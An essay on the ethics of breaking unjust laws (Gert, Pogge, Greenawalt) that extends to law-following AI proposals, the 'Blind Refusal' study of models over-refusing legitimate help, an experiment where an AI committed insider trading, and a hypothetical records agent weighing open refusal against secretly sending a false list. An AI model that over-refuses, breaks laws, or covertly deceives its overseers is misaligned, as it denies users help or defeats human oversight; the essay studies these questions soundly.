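Pogge asks when justice *requires* people to break the law. He thinks the clear cases are those in which a person has strong reasons to believe that the law is unjust, that complying would cause substantial harm, and that disobeying would not sacrifice much greater benefits, cause comparable harm, or place an unreasonable burden on the person who disobeys. He thinks typical Germans who knew of a Jew in hiding met all these conditions. They knew, or should have known, that internment was unjust and very harmful, and those who could plausibly plead ignorance usually faced no risk for not reporting.

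Pogge and Gert therefore agree that Anna must not report her neighbor. Pogge's conditions don't show that she has to hide him, because she could hardly claim not to know he was in her attic, and the burden on her might be unreasonable.

Pogge's conditions concern the effects of one person's compliance, while Gert's test concerns a permission to break the law that everyone knows about. Suppose a law orders bailiffs to evict tenants who are a week behind with the rent. A bailiff who has good reason to think the law unjust is told to evict a sick man in January. If he reports that nobody answered the door, the landlord will lose a little rent and nobody will find out. This seems to meet all of Pogge's conditions, so justice would require him to break the law.

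Gert would first ask whether any impartial person could defend the law. Someone might argue that quick evictions make owners more willing to rent to poor people. If that defense is reasonable, the bailiff has a duty to carry out evictions, and his false report breaks the sixth, ninth and tenth rules. If everyone knew that bailiffs could quietly ignore eviction laws they thought unjust, whether tenants kept their homes would depend on which bailiff came. Some impartial people might still make an exception for the sick in winter, so the false report could be weakly justified. Gert's test would not require it unless the eviction itself were unjustified.

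### Whether an unjust law has any claim to obedience

The philosopher David Lyons, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, argues that there was no moral presumption in favor of obeying the law under American slavery, British rule in India or the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation in the southern United States. In his view, people who resisted these regimes needed no justification for breaking the law. Gert would say that they did need a justification and had an excellent one. The disagreement makes little practical difference to someone rescuing a fugitive.

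Greenawalt points out that most of Germany's criminal and civil law did not change radically under Hitler. He distinguishes laws that coordinate or restrain citizens, such as traffic laws and laws against violence, from laws that mainly keep the government in power, such as a ban on listening to foreign broadcasts. Even under an unjust regime, citizens can have a duty to obey laws that coordinate or restrain them if the burdens are fair. They have no duty to keep the regime in power, although they should consider whether something worse would replace it. Gert's test gives similar results. Impartial people wouldn't want everyone to know that drivers may ignore red lights because the government is wicked, but they could easily allow people to listen to foreign broadcasts.

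Greenawalt also asks whether the natural duty to obey covers particular unjust laws under an acceptable government. A natural duty, in his sense, is one that people have as persons or members of a society, without having agreed to it. Some theorists say the duty to obey does cover unjust laws, because citizens who thought they had to obey only just laws would disobey many just laws by mistake. Gert also appeals to this fallibility. Writers in the natural law tradition take the opposite view. Thomas Aquinas held that laws contrary to human good don't bind in conscience, except perhaps to avoid "scandal or disturbance", and John Finnis denies that unjust laws create any moral obligation of their own.

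Greenawalt's position is in between. He thinks obeying a clearly unjust law usually supports an injustice, while disobeying it may weaken a legal system worth supporting. He treats the duty not to support injustice and the duty to support the legal system as roughly canceling each other, so people should consider the likely effects of what they do. If they aren't firmly convinced that the law is unjust, perhaps they should obey it without weighing those effects. But they can have no duty to the state to obey a law that requires them to treat fellow citizens as subhuman. He would therefore agree with Gert that Anna does no wrong to the state or her fellow citizens by hiding her neighbor.

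Greenawalt is more lenient about lesser injustices. He might accept the market trader's secret evasion of the surcharge if it weakens an unjust rule and doesn't harm the town's other laws. Gert would also ask whether the trader could accept everyone knowing that people may evade such charges in secret. The two disagree most about laws that are merely foolish. Greenawalt thinks the natural duty doesn't apply to an evidently foolish law, or to a situation in which even general disobedience wouldn't harm the state's proper aims. Gert's ninth rule covers these laws too, so a person who breaks one still needs a justification, though it may not have to be very strong.

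## What AI systems are told to do about bad laws, and what they do

Someone who thinks a law is unjust or foolish can decide whether to break it. For an AI system, developers make much of that decision in advance, when they train it and write its instructions. Some legal scholars want developers to build systems that obey the law, and they have had to consider what such a system should do when the law is bad.

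### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should refuse to break the law for the people they work for. It defines an AI agent as a system that can do anything a person can do at a computer, and do it as well as a human expert. A law-following agent refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that books a hotel room. The assistant wouldn't blackmail the hotelier or hack the booking system to get a lower price, even if its user didn't mind.

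O'Keefe and colleagues contrast a law-following agent, which is loyal to the person who instructs it but only within the law, with what they call an "AI henchman". A henchman is also loyal to that person, but treats the law only as a source of risk to them. It avoids crimes that would probably lead to a lawsuit, but commits those that nobody is likely to trace.

They worry most about governments. A ruler who wants to do something illegal normally needs officials to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) lists what holds human officials back, including fear of prison, damage to their reputation, the unpleasantness of a lawsuit and their own morality. By default, an AI agent that just does what its principal intends would lack many of these restraints. Lawsuits can't easily replace them, because immunity rules protect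 the state and its officials, and officials who commit crimes may hope for a pardon. The workshop's participants disagreed about how well liability would restrain private companies that use AI agents, but few disputed that it would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials.

Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can read laws in ordinary language and reason about them. An agent could look up the relevant law, track changes to it and ask a lawyer about hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues also want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them any rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, considers legal duties without legal personhood the proposal's central innovation.

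O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and they don't insist that agents obey every law. They point out that preventing an agent from murdering matters much more than preventing it from jaywalking. They also think an agent should perhaps sometimes be able to do something that may turn out to be illegal. They would let nobody deploy an agent for sensitive government work until a test had shown that it follows the law. They are unsure what to require of private companies, and they consider milder rules, such as making developers disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow.

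An agent also needs a way to decide what the law requires. If it relies on its own reading, it may reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict what a court would decide, which would tie it to a human authority. But some laws that bind the executive are unlikely to come before a court. When predicting a ruling, the agent would also have to ignore some ways of influencing it, such as bribing the judge or hiding evidence, since they don't affect whether the act is legal.

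Obedient agents could make judges more powerful too. If one district judge could change how every agent in the country interpreted a law, that judge's mistakes would spread at once, and people would have a strong motive to pressure the judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to a panel of randomly chosen judges.

All this protects people mainly against rulers who break the law, and less against rulers who can change it. Suppose a president orders AI agents to help detain journalists without charge. A law-following agent refuses because the order is illegal. If the legislature then authorizes the detentions and the courts uphold the statute, the agent no longer has that reason to refuse. It could still have another, since O'Keefe and colleagues say that law need not be the only constraint on an agent and that agents may do their own moral reasoning. But their proposal does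 not settle what an agent should do when its moral reasoning conflicts with the law.

### Why use law at all?

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys legal alignment, a field that includes law-following AI. It distinguishes three ways developers could use law. An AI system could comply with the content of laws, so that one asked to advertise a product would not make fraudulent claims. It could use lawyers' methods of interpretation to work out what an ambiguous instruction such as "respect privacy" means. Or its developers could borrow legal structures, such as the duties of an agent to a principal. Questions about unjust laws arise most directly for the first approach.

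The main argument for that approach is that somebody has to choose the rules, and laws at least come from elected legislatures and are interpreted by independent courts. AI companies now mostly write the rules themselves, with little input from the public. O'Keefe and colleagues recall that in early 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a white couple, though it would draw couples of other races. Google had been trying to make Gemini's pictures more diverse, and critics concluded that the company was imposing its employees' politics on everyone else.

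Law also has practical advantages. People broadly agree on where to find it, and legal rules tend to be clearer than ethical maxims. Courts can settle disputes about what a law means, while ethics has no comparable procedure. Boeglin adds that statutes and court decisions provide many worked examples for training, and that lawyers agree about whether an act is legal more often than people agree about whether it is ethical. He also thinks users may accept a refusal more readily for a legal reason than for a purely ethical one.

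Kolt and colleagues mention another advantage of aligning AI systems to the law. Legislatures and courts keep the law up to date, so a system's target changes whenever the law does.

These are good reasons to prefer law to a company's private rules in a working democracy, but they are much weaker elsewhere. Kolt and colleagues say that law's legitimacy comes from fair and accountable institutions, and Boeglin limits his argument from legitimacy to democratic countries. A dictator's decrees may be clear, easy to find and useful as training data, but citizens had no part in making them. Automatic updating is also a disadvantage if the government is getting worse, because a system that follows each change in the law will follow the repressive ones too.

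Boeglin sees some of this danger. He likes that legal alignment lets developers adapt a system to the laws and culture of each country, so nobody has to impose one set of values on the whole world. But some countries embrace discrimination by race, religion or sex, and he worries that an AI system might absorb those values.

### What the proposals say about unjust laws

Kolt and colleagues say that "a robustly aligned AI system will not comply" with a law that supports genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less certain about laws that reflect or worsen existing inequalities without being openly immoral. For example, they ask whether an AI system should uphold a tax that harms most of the population but that nobody has challenged in court, or a tax that mainly harms a minority with too little political power to change it.

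They see a danger in letting AI systems choose which laws to follow. This could make the law less certain, so that it no longer applied equally to everyone, and eventually erode the rule of law. One possible answer is to align systems with the human rights in international law, even where a country's own laws violate them. This would give a system a public standard for rejecting some domestic laws, so its developers wouldn't have to invent one. It would probably help more with slavery than with taxes, since people who agree that everyone has equal rights can still disagree about which taxes are fair.

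Kolt and colleagues' answer about slavery is hard to reconcile with their claim that legal alignment is a "lower bound", meaning that obeying the law is necessary for safe and ethical AI but not sufficient. If obeying every law were necessary, a system that refused to return an enslaved person to a slaveholder would fall below the bound. The claim makes sense only if the bound leaves out laws like the one requiring that return, and then developers need some way to recognize such laws other than reading more law.

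It can also be wrong to follow an ordinary law on a particular occasion. Kolt and colleagues mention people who speed in a medical emergency, which an autonomous car that perfectly obeyed traffic laws would never do. They point out that the law sometimes excuses or justifies a breach, for example through a defense of necessity. A system that understood such defenses could therefore speed to a hospital in some cases and still follow the law as a whole.

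That doesn't help with civil disobedience, where protesters usually have no legal defense. Kolt and colleagues think such acts can be morally desirable, and that people's ability to resist the law is a strength of the legal system. They worry that AI systems that never resisted it would cause new and perhaps harder problems. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly expect that legal systems need some disobedience to develop. Neither group gives a procedure for deciding when an AI system should break the law.

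Boeglin is less willing to treat AI as a special case. He accepts that law has serious flaws, including that it can reinforce an unequal distribution of power, but he thinks the remedy is to reform it for everybody. He sees no reason why AI should follow different rules from humans.

However, Boeglin's reply doesn't quite describe the rules people live under. The law tells a citizen to report a fugitive and threatens a penalty, but the citizen can still refuse. Developers who build an AI system that cannot refuse hold it to a stricter standard than the law has ever been able to impose on people. The difference matters most to a government that needs a lot of help to enforce a wicked law.

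Boeglin's own version of legal alignment allows some breaches. The United States has hundreds of thousands of laws and regulatory provisions, and he says that nobody can obey all of them. He therefore suggests that law should guide an AI system without governing it completely. The system could focus on avoiding serious risks of breaking laws that carry meaningful penalties and officials regularly enforce.

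Boeglin's suggestion would keep obscure regulations from paralyzing an AI system, but enforcement is a poor guide to whether a law should be obeyed. Governments often enforce their worst laws eagerly. The Fugitive Slave Act carried heavy penalties, while many sensible safety rules go unenforced for lack of inspectors. An agent that followed only Boeglin's suggestion would also come close to the henchman that O'Keefe and colleagues want to avoid, since it would give the most weight to laws that could get somebody into trouble if broken.

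An earlier procedure by O'Keefe, which Boeglin reproduces, has a similar weakness:

1. If an act is clearly illegal, the AI system doesn't do it.
2. If the act may be illegal, the system gives a human or AI adviser all the relevant information and asks what legal consequences to expect. It then weighs these consequences against the benefit to its user before it decides.
3. Otherwise, it does the act.

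The procedure is easy to follow, but none of its steps depends on whether the law is just. A system that used it would obey a clear order to report a fugitive. In the second step, harm to other people counts only if it affects the legal consequences or the user's benefit.

### What developers write down

AI companies also publish documents that set out how they want their models to behave. Anthropic calls its document for the Claude models a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Kolt and colleagues report that OpenAI requires its models to comply with applicable laws. The Model Spec also ranks instructions in a "chain of command" to settle which one a model should follow when two conflict. Kolt and colleagues think hard questions remain about which rules or values a model should put first.

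Anthropic's original constitution, from 2023, borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Kolt and colleagues say that its values could conflict and that it gave little guidance about what to do when they did. Anthropic revised the document in 2026, partly to deal with this problem, and the new version no longer incorporates either text.

Kolt and colleagues complain that companies write such documents without the public scrutiny that legislation receives, and that the documents explain broad principles with only a few examples. OpenAI's instruction to "uphold fairness", for instance, comes with a handful of short scenarios, whereas a court interpreting a similar phrase could look at many earlier decisions. The documents have been growing longer and more detailed, which partly answers the complaint about examples but not the one about scrutiny.

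A model may break the law despite its developer's written instruction to obey it. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the usual training methods often fail in current models. A model may also overgeneralize from its training and refuse to help with perfectly acceptable things, and researchers have found many cases of this.

### Blind refusal

A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests often refuses harmless ones that look similar. One test includes the question "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?", which is safe but contains a worrying phrase. Other researchers compared 32 models and found that those with higher safety scores also tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

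*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studies a different mistake. Here the user does want to break a rule, but the rule doesn't deserve compliance, at least in the user's situation. The paper calls such a rule "defeated". For example, a user might want to get around a housing policy that discriminates against families, or a workplace rule that the employer changed retroactively. Blind refusal is the paper's term for a model's tendency to refuse such requests without regard to whether the rule is defensible.

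They sorted their cases into five families:

- *Controls.* The rule is just, comes from a legitimate authority and applies fairly, so a model should refuse to help the user evade it.
- *Illegitimate authority.* Whoever made the rule had no right to, perhaps because they seized power or went beyond their jurisdiction.
- *Defective content.* The rule itself is bad. It may be arbitrary, obsolete or very costly to the people it binds.
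- *Unfair application.* The rule is sound in principle, but someone enforces it selectively, applies it retroactively or denies people an appeal.
- *Justified exception.* The rule is valid and the authority applies it properly, but the user has a compelling reason to break it, such as an urgent need or a conscientious objection.

The researchers paired each of these families with 19 types of authority, including governments, families, employers, landlords, schools, religious groups and the algorithms of online platforms. After leaving out combinations that made little sense, they had 1,290 cases, each with a request of 50 to 200 words in the voice of an ordinary person asking for help. Only 256, or about a fifth, involve rules made by national, local or international government bodies.

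A language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote the cases. The researchers told it to make users ask for help with the prohibited act itself, since users in earlier versions had often just wanted help with a complaint. Other automated checks then rejected a case if the story was implausible, if a reasonable person could plausibly defend the rule, or if the evasion involved something like forgery, which would give a model a separate reason to refuse. Two human reviewers later examined 200 of the finished cases, and each accepted 98%.

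The researchers gave every case to 18 model configurations from seven families: Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Nemotron. They included large and small models, and two configurations had reasoning switched off. GPT-5.4 judged the responses without being told which model had written them. It counted a response as help only if it gave concrete advice the user could follow to get around the rule. Everything else counted as a refusal, including long, sympathetic answers that suggested a lawful alternative.

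The models refused 75.4% of requests to evade defeated rules (14,650 of 19,430). They helped with the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of the controls. So whether a rule deserved compliance affected their responses, but far less than the researchers think it should have.

The researchers flagged 57.4% of the defeated-rule cases because a helpful answer would require inherently dangerous knowledge, such as how to get around computer security. In the unflagged cases, the models still refused 59.6% of the time. These figures imply that the models helped with about 40% of the requests in the unflagged cases and about 13% in the flagged ones. Caution about dangerous knowledge therefore seems to explain a good part of the result, but it can't account for most refusals in the unflagged cases.

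#### Recognizing a bad rule and refusing anyway

GPT-5.4 also judged whether each response engaged with the reason against the rule. To count, a response had to consider whether there was real doubt that the rule should be obeyed, even if it concluded that the rule was fine. Sympathy alone did not count. The models met this standard in 57.5% of their responses about defeated rules and in 4.5% of those about controls.

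It would be easy to misread the first figure as the share of responses that engaged with the reason and then refused. It includes responses that helped. Pattison and colleagues also report that 56.5% of the refusals engaged with the reason, which is enough to reconstruct the full breakdown:

| Responses about defeated rules | Engaged with the reason against the rule | Did not engage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
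| Helped | 14.9% | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Refused | 42.6% | 32.8% | 75.4% |
| Total | 57.5% | 42.5% | 100% |

The models helped in about 26% of the responses that engaged with the reason and about 23% of those that didn't, so thinking about whether the rule deserved compliance made very little difference. This supports the paper's view that the models' refusals are largely disconnected from their moral reasoning. "Blind" is also a slightly misleading word for many of the refusals, since the model had noticed what was wrong with the rule and refused anyway.

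The exact numbers in the table are less reliable than the overall refusal rate. Two people checked 200 of GPT-5.4's judgments and agreed almost perfectly with those about whether a response helped. They agreed much less with those about whether a response engaged with the reason, because GPT-5.4 tended to label responses as engaging when the two people did not. The true share that engaged is therefore probably below 57.5%.

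#### Differences between models

The models varied widely in how often they helped with requests to evade defeated rules. The five GPT-5.4 configurations helped with 7.7% to 10.8% of these requests. Reasoning made no visible difference to the full-size model, which helped with 9.7% when it reasoned first and 9.9% when it didn't. Grok 4 helped with 58.0%, the most of any model, but it also helped with 33.5% of the controls.

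Pattison and colleagues conclude that Grok 4 is more permissive but no better at telling good rules from bad ones. The second claim depends on how one compares the help rates. Grok 4's rate was 24.5 percentage points higher for defeated rules than for controls, slightly more than the average gap of about 20 points. But it was less than twice as likely to help with a defeated rule as with a control, while the models as a group were almost six times as likely. A person could prefer Grok 4 if they worry more about leaving users without help than about helping people break good rules.

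The authors judge that Gemini and Claude did best, because they considered the legitimacy of rules more consistently than the other models. No model helped often in the defeated-rule cases and rarely in the control cases. All these models were available by early April 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

How often models helped also depended on the reason against the rule. They helped most often, in 32.9% of responses, when the authority was illegitimate, and least often, in 22.7%, when the rule was valid but the user had a good reason for an exception. The researchers suggest that models may find it easier to recognize a claim about who made a rule than one about its content or application.

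#### How serious is the problem?

Pattison and colleagues fear that models will make it harder to learn how to cope with bad rules. People have long shared such advice in public forums, where others can read it later. If they ask a chatbot in private instead and it refuses, nobody posts new advice for others to read.

Not every refusal in the study is a failure. If a tenant asks how to get around an unfair rule and the model directs her to a tribunal that could quickly overturn it, she may be better off than if she had broken the rule. The study still counts that answer as a refusal because it doesn't help her get around the rule. The 75.4% figure therefore measures how often models declined to help users break bad rules, not how often they left users with nothing useful.

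The researchers also made sure that a careful reader could tell from each request whether the rule was defeated. Outside an experiment, a model usually has only the user's account, and someone who says his employer changed a rule retroactively may be mistaken or lying. A developer could reasonably want a model to be more cautious than a reader who knows the story is true, but that would hardly justify refusing nine requests out of ten.

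The paper lists other limitations. Its check for dangerous knowledge may have flagged too many cases, which would leave mostly low-stakes requests in the safer group. GPT-5.4 classified about 70% of the refusals as mentioning some harm unrelated to the rule's authority, such as physical danger or legal trouble for the user. The paper calls this figure too high, so the study may understate how often models refuse only because a rule exists. And because the checks removed every rule that a reasonable person might defend, the results don't show how models treat disputed rules such as copyright law or a drinking age of 21.

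The study also provides little evidence about obedience to *law*. Most of its rules come from employers, landlords, schools and other private bodies, and the researchers varied whether evading them was legal. A tenant who keeps a cat against her landlord's wishes may be breaking a contract, but she usually isn't committing a crime. O'Keefe and colleagues would not require an agent to refuse every request to help evade such a rule. If models refuse anyway, their training has made them more deferential to rules than the proposals for law-following AI require.

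### Do AI agents obey the law themselves?

When an AI system acts instead of only giving a user advice, it can itself break a law or carry out an unjust one. It might do either while filing documents, moving money or controlling access to a building. Kolt and colleagues found that most legal tests of AI systems measure how well the systems perform tasks such as finding statutes or interpreting contracts. A system can do very well on these tests and still break the law.

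Some researchers have begun to test whether AI systems comply with the law. Several existing benchmarks cover narrow areas, such as the European Union's data protection rules and its AI Act. Kolt and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Scheurer and others in which an AI system engaged in insider trading. The experiment shows that a capable system may break an important law, but it doesn't measure how often agents do so in ordinary work.

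Kolt and colleagues describe what broader tests could look like. Researchers might ask a coding agent to build a website and check whether it fills the pages with copyrighted material or first asks for permission. They would need to repeat each test, because the same agent can act differently on different runs. They could also give people the same tasks, since an agent's rate of lawbreaking means little without knowing how often human workers break the same laws. Agents trained to pass the tests might still break the law in ways that are harder to detect, so testers should also look for failures that the standard benchmarks miss.

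A test that scored only legality would also reward obedience to unjust laws. Suppose an agent at a housing office is ordered to search the tenancy records for members of a persecuted minority and send their addresses to the police. If a statute requires the search, an agent that carries it out gets full marks, and an agent that refuses fails. Pattison and colleagues avoided this mistake by including both good and bad rules and counting a refusal to help break a rule as correct only when the rule was good. A test of agents could do the same by giving them matching tasks under just and unjust laws, and counting obedience to an unjust law as a failure when it would seriously harm someone.

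## Could Gert's test govern an AI system?

Anyone who tests whether agents obey unjust laws needs a way to tell which laws an agent should refuse to carry out. Gert's test is one candidate, though hardly anyone has tried it on machines. The earliest attempt seems to be a workshop paper, *Towards the Ethical Robot* (Gips, 1991), which listed Gert's ten rules and suggested that programmers could base an automated system of ethical reasoning on them.

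Gips had first considered theories that judge an act by the total happiness it produces. A robot following such a theory would have to predict and add up everyone's happiness, and Gips doubted that anyone could measure happiness well enough. A list of rules seemed more promising, but the robot would also have to know when to break a rule, and Gips found Gert's answer to that "reasonable but tough to implement". Gert's second step also requires prediction, because it involves comparing two imagined worlds. The problem is less severe, since the robot would only have to judge which world is worse, and only when somebody wants to break a rule.

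Other writers who applied Gert's theory to computing, such as Moor, mostly used it to judge what people do with computers. No published work seems to use the test to decide when an AI system may break a law. This section therefore extends Gert's theory to a case he doesn't discuss, and he might have rejected parts of it.

### Can the rules bind a machine?

Gert's rules apply to rational persons who are responsible for what they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a moral agent must meet intellectual and volitional conditions. Today's AI systems plausibly meet many of the intellectual conditions, but people disagree about whether a machine has a will.

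Gert's argument for accepting the rules also applies poorly to machines. It relies on beliefs that all moral agents share, which in McMaster University's notes include that everybody can be deceived and that nobody wants to suffer harm. Language models are easy to deceive, but a system that feels no pain and loses nothing when switched off would have no self-interested reason to accept rules against harm. Such a system also couldn't act irrationally in Gert's sense, because it couldn't harm itself.

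Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that current reasoning models are emergent agents that respond weakly to reasons, and that more advanced ones will become genuine agents. If she is right, Gert's rules may one day bind AI systems directly.

People can use the test without settling this. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* distinguishes "explicit" ethical agents, which can apply ethical principles to many situations, from "full" ethical agents, which also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. He points out that a chess program plays well without being conscious, and thinks a machine might make good ethical decisions in the same way. If it makes bad ones, people can repair it instead of punishing it.

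Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, similarly measures a system's behavior against a chosen moral standard without asking whether the system is a moral agent. Legal alignment can use law as the standard in the same way. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an AI system could follow the rules that would apply to it if it were human, whether or not those rules legally apply to it.

Gert's rules can serve as such a standard. An agent "breaks" the ninth rule when it does something that would be illegal if a person did it, but the people who build, deploy and instruct the agent are responsible. The agent can't be arrogant, but the company that develops it acts arrogantly, in Gert's sense, if it gives its own agent an exception that it wouldn't want other companies to give theirs.

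Mistakes by machines are also harder to excuse. Baum describes an air traffic controller who has worked for many hours, has nobody to take over, and starts making dangerous mistakes from exhaustion. Few people would call that immoral, but Baum doesn't think we should make the same allowance for engineered systems. Gert's test gives another reason not to. Developers can measure a system's error rate before releasing it, so they knowingly accept its mistakes along with its successes.

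### Who should apply the test?

An AI agent could apply the test itself whenever obeying a law seemed wrong. Moor doesn't think the agent would need an algorithm that always gives the right answer, since people act ethically without one. A language model can at least write out answers to Gert's ten questions, but it is less clear that those answers would affect what it does. Pattison and colleagues found that models often discussed what was wrong with a rule and still refused to help the user break it. A model could likewise go through both of Gert's steps correctly and then do what it would have done anyway.

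Developers could instead apply the test when they write the rules their agents will follow. The second step is hardly hypothetical for them, because everyone can read an exception they publish.

Moor's 1999 article is the closest precedent, because it applies Gert's two steps to policies as well as single acts. In Moor's example, an airline that lets computers fly its planes discovers a dangerous bug in the software. Passengers count on the airline's policy of flying on time, but any rational, impartial person would let it ground the planes. Moor says the airline can write this exception into the policy and advocate it publicly. An AI developer could likewise announce that its agents will not help detain people for their religion, even if a statute requires it.

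Developers also have to decide how far their agents should go to prevent harm. Baum imagines robots that follow a moral theory everyone accepts. A family sends one out for groceries and it never returns, because the theory requires it to build wells for the world's poorest people instead. Gert's theory avoids this result because it makes following the moral ideals optional, so a developer can build an agent that does the shopping.

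The same distinction can limit lawbreaking. A cautious developer could let an agent refuse to cause serious harm when a law commands it, but not let it break laws to prevent harm that others cause. Such an agent would refuse to help detain members of a minority, but it wouldn't hack into police computers to delete those people's names. It would also fail to help some people whom a human would be justified in breaking the law to help.

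Finally, reviewers could apply the test after an agent has acted, when they can check facts that the agent had to take on trust. Moor suggests judging a machine's ethical competence mainly by the justifications it gives, since people often disagree about the right decision. But if a model's moral reasoning has little influence on what it does, a good justification is weak evidence of that competence.

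Reviewers can get better evidence by using Gert's first step as an experiment. They can rerun an AI agent's decision with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a human official's decision. Suppose an agent refused to give a ministry the addresses of one religious group. Reviewers could repeat the request with a different religion, or a different party in government. If the agent now complies, an irrelevant fact affected its decision. They could also change a relevant fact, such as whether the ministry wants to arrest these people or send them flood warnings, and see whether the decision changes as it should.

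These uses work best together. Developers can publicly decide which kinds of exception an agent may make, but only the agent is there to recognize a case when it comes up, and only reviewers can find out how often the agent was right.

### One model, many copies

Gert's test counts the harm that would result if a violation became general practice. A clerk who backdates a form for a poor family can object that this harm is imaginary, because no other clerk will hear of what she did. A developer can't make the same objection, because a model that is allowed to backdate forms for applicants who seem to deserve sympathy will do so in every office that uses it. The developer's estimate of the harm is therefore close to an ordinary forecast.

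The match is imperfect because Gert's "everyone" includes careless and frightened people, while copies of one model have much the same abilities, and developers can test them. In this respect, a well-tested model is more like an ambulance crew than like the racing driver who vouches for her own skill. But copies of a model may misread a law in the same way everywhere until somebody notices, whereas people make different mistakes, and a clerk who misreads a law usually affects one office.

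A developer must also be willing to let other developers make the same kind of exception. If one company may program its agents to ignore whatever laws its staff consider indefensible, then a company whose owner thinks all taxes are theft may program its agents to ignore tax laws. The developer has to define the exception by something that others can recognize, such as detaining people for their religion.

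Once people know about an exception, some will lie to take advantage of it. The drivers who ran red lights by mistake believed they had an emergency, but an AI system also deals with users who invent one, and they can try many versions of a story until one works. If an agent may disclose a confidential address to save somebody from persecution, a violent man could tell it that the police are about to arrest his former wife for her beliefs and that he needs her address to warn her.

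This problem is much smaller when the exception only lets the agent refuse, because a liar usually gains little by persuading an agent not to act. However, a tax debtor might try to convince the agent that the tax office is persecuting him.

### Eleven wrong exceptions for each right one

Even a very accurate agent can be wrong in most of the exceptions it makes. Suppose AI agents in a country's public offices handle 10 million requests a year. In 1,000 of these, following the law would mean helping carry out an indefensible law. The agents recognize 90% of those cases and misjudge 0.1% of the other 9,999,000 requests. The table compares them with agents that always obey.

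| | Agents that always obey | Agents that make exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Right exceptions | 0 | 900 |
| Wrong exceptions | 0 | 9,999 |
| Indefensible laws carried out | 1,000 | 100 |
| Requests handled correctly | 99.99% | 99.90% |

The agents make about 11 wrong exceptions for each right one. They rarely misjudge an ordinary request, but they handle so many that these mistakes outnumber the right exceptions. To make no more wrong exceptions than right ones, they could misjudge at most about one ordinary request in 11,000. If another 10,000 people a year lied to get an exception and half of them succeeded, the agents would make almost 17 wrong exceptions for each right one.

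The last row shows why the share of correct decisions is a poor way to compare the agents. Baum calls a system sufficiently ethical if enough of its behavior fits the chosen standard, but does not say how much is enough. A reviewer who only counted correct decisions would rank the agents that always obey above the others, even though they carry out all the indefensible laws.

Whether 11 mistaken exceptions for every justified one are acceptable depends on what the agents do when they make an exception. Suppose they stop, tell the official that they won't continue, and leave the matter to a person, who spends an hour on each mistaken refusal. The mistakes would take 9,999 hours to handle, about a year's work for five or six people. In return, the agents would refuse 900 orders to carry out an indefensible law. It is hard to imagine an impartial person who wouldn't accept this result.

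If the agents secretly changed records instead, the same mistakes would put 9,999 false entries into tax, medical and property records, and nobody would know where they were. An agent's judgment can therefore be good enough to let it refuse openly but not nearly good enough to let it deceive people.

Having reviewers check each exception would remove many of the mistakes. At ten minutes each, the 10,899 exceptions would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. If the reviewers upheld 95% of the right exceptions and 2% of the wrong ones, 855 right and 200 wrong would remain. But reviewers who worked for the government behind the indefensible laws might uphold none of the exceptions, so the review helps only if that government can't choose or dismiss the reviewers.

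### A decree and a city's records

Suppose a decree requires a city to list all members of a religious minority so that the police can detain them. The mayor's office tells the AI agent that manages the city's records to identify these people from marriage, school and burial records and send their names and addresses to the police. The agent could comply, refuse openly, refuse and report the order to a lawful outside body, or secretly send a false list.

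#### Describing the four options

Many of Gert's ten questions have the same answers whichever option the agent takes. Many people would lose their freedom and perhaps their lives because of the list, and they don't want to be on it. A government sometimes has a duty to deprive its citizens of freedom, as when it imprisons offenders, but nobody has accused these people of an offense, and the decree isn't a punishment for breaking a moral rule.

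The options differ mainly in which rules the agent breaks. If it compiles the list, it breaks the fourth rule, "Do not deprive of freedom", because the list greatly increases the chance that the police will find these people. It can't appeal to its role, any more than a getaway driver can. If it refuses, it breaks only the ninth rule, "Obey the law". Reporting to an outside body might also break a promise of confidentiality. Providing a false list breaks the sixth rule, "Do not deceive", as well as the ninth.

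If the agent left some names out without saying so, it would be deceiving the officials. Gert points out that a person is usually allowed to stay silent, which is neither lying nor telling the truth. But someone with a duty to provide information doesn't have that option, so a doctor who withholds a diagnosis is deceiving the patient. A records agent's job is to give the city complete answers, so the officials would assume the list was complete. To refuse openly, the agent has to tell them that it has not done what they asked, but it doesn't have to tell them who belongs to the minority.

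#### Comparing the consequences

The next step is to imagine everyone knowing that agents may act in each of these ways when they receive such an order.

| What the agent does | What would happen if everyone knew that agents may do this | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles the list | Any government could quickly find the members of any group, and people would avoid schools and registry offices | Unjustified |
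| Refuses openly | Clerks would sometimes have to do a lawful task that an agent had misjudged | Strongly justified |
| Refuses and reports the order | Outside bodies would receive many mistaken reports, some with confidential information | Strongly or weakly justified, depending on the safeguards |
| Secretly sends a false list | Nobody could fully trust a record that an agent kept | Weakly justified at best |

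Open refusal passes Gert's test easily because people can correct a mistaken refusal. Suppose a school asks the agent how many pupils will be absent on a religious holiday, and the agent misunderstands the request and refuses. The school learns of the refusal at once, and someone can count the pupils by hand.

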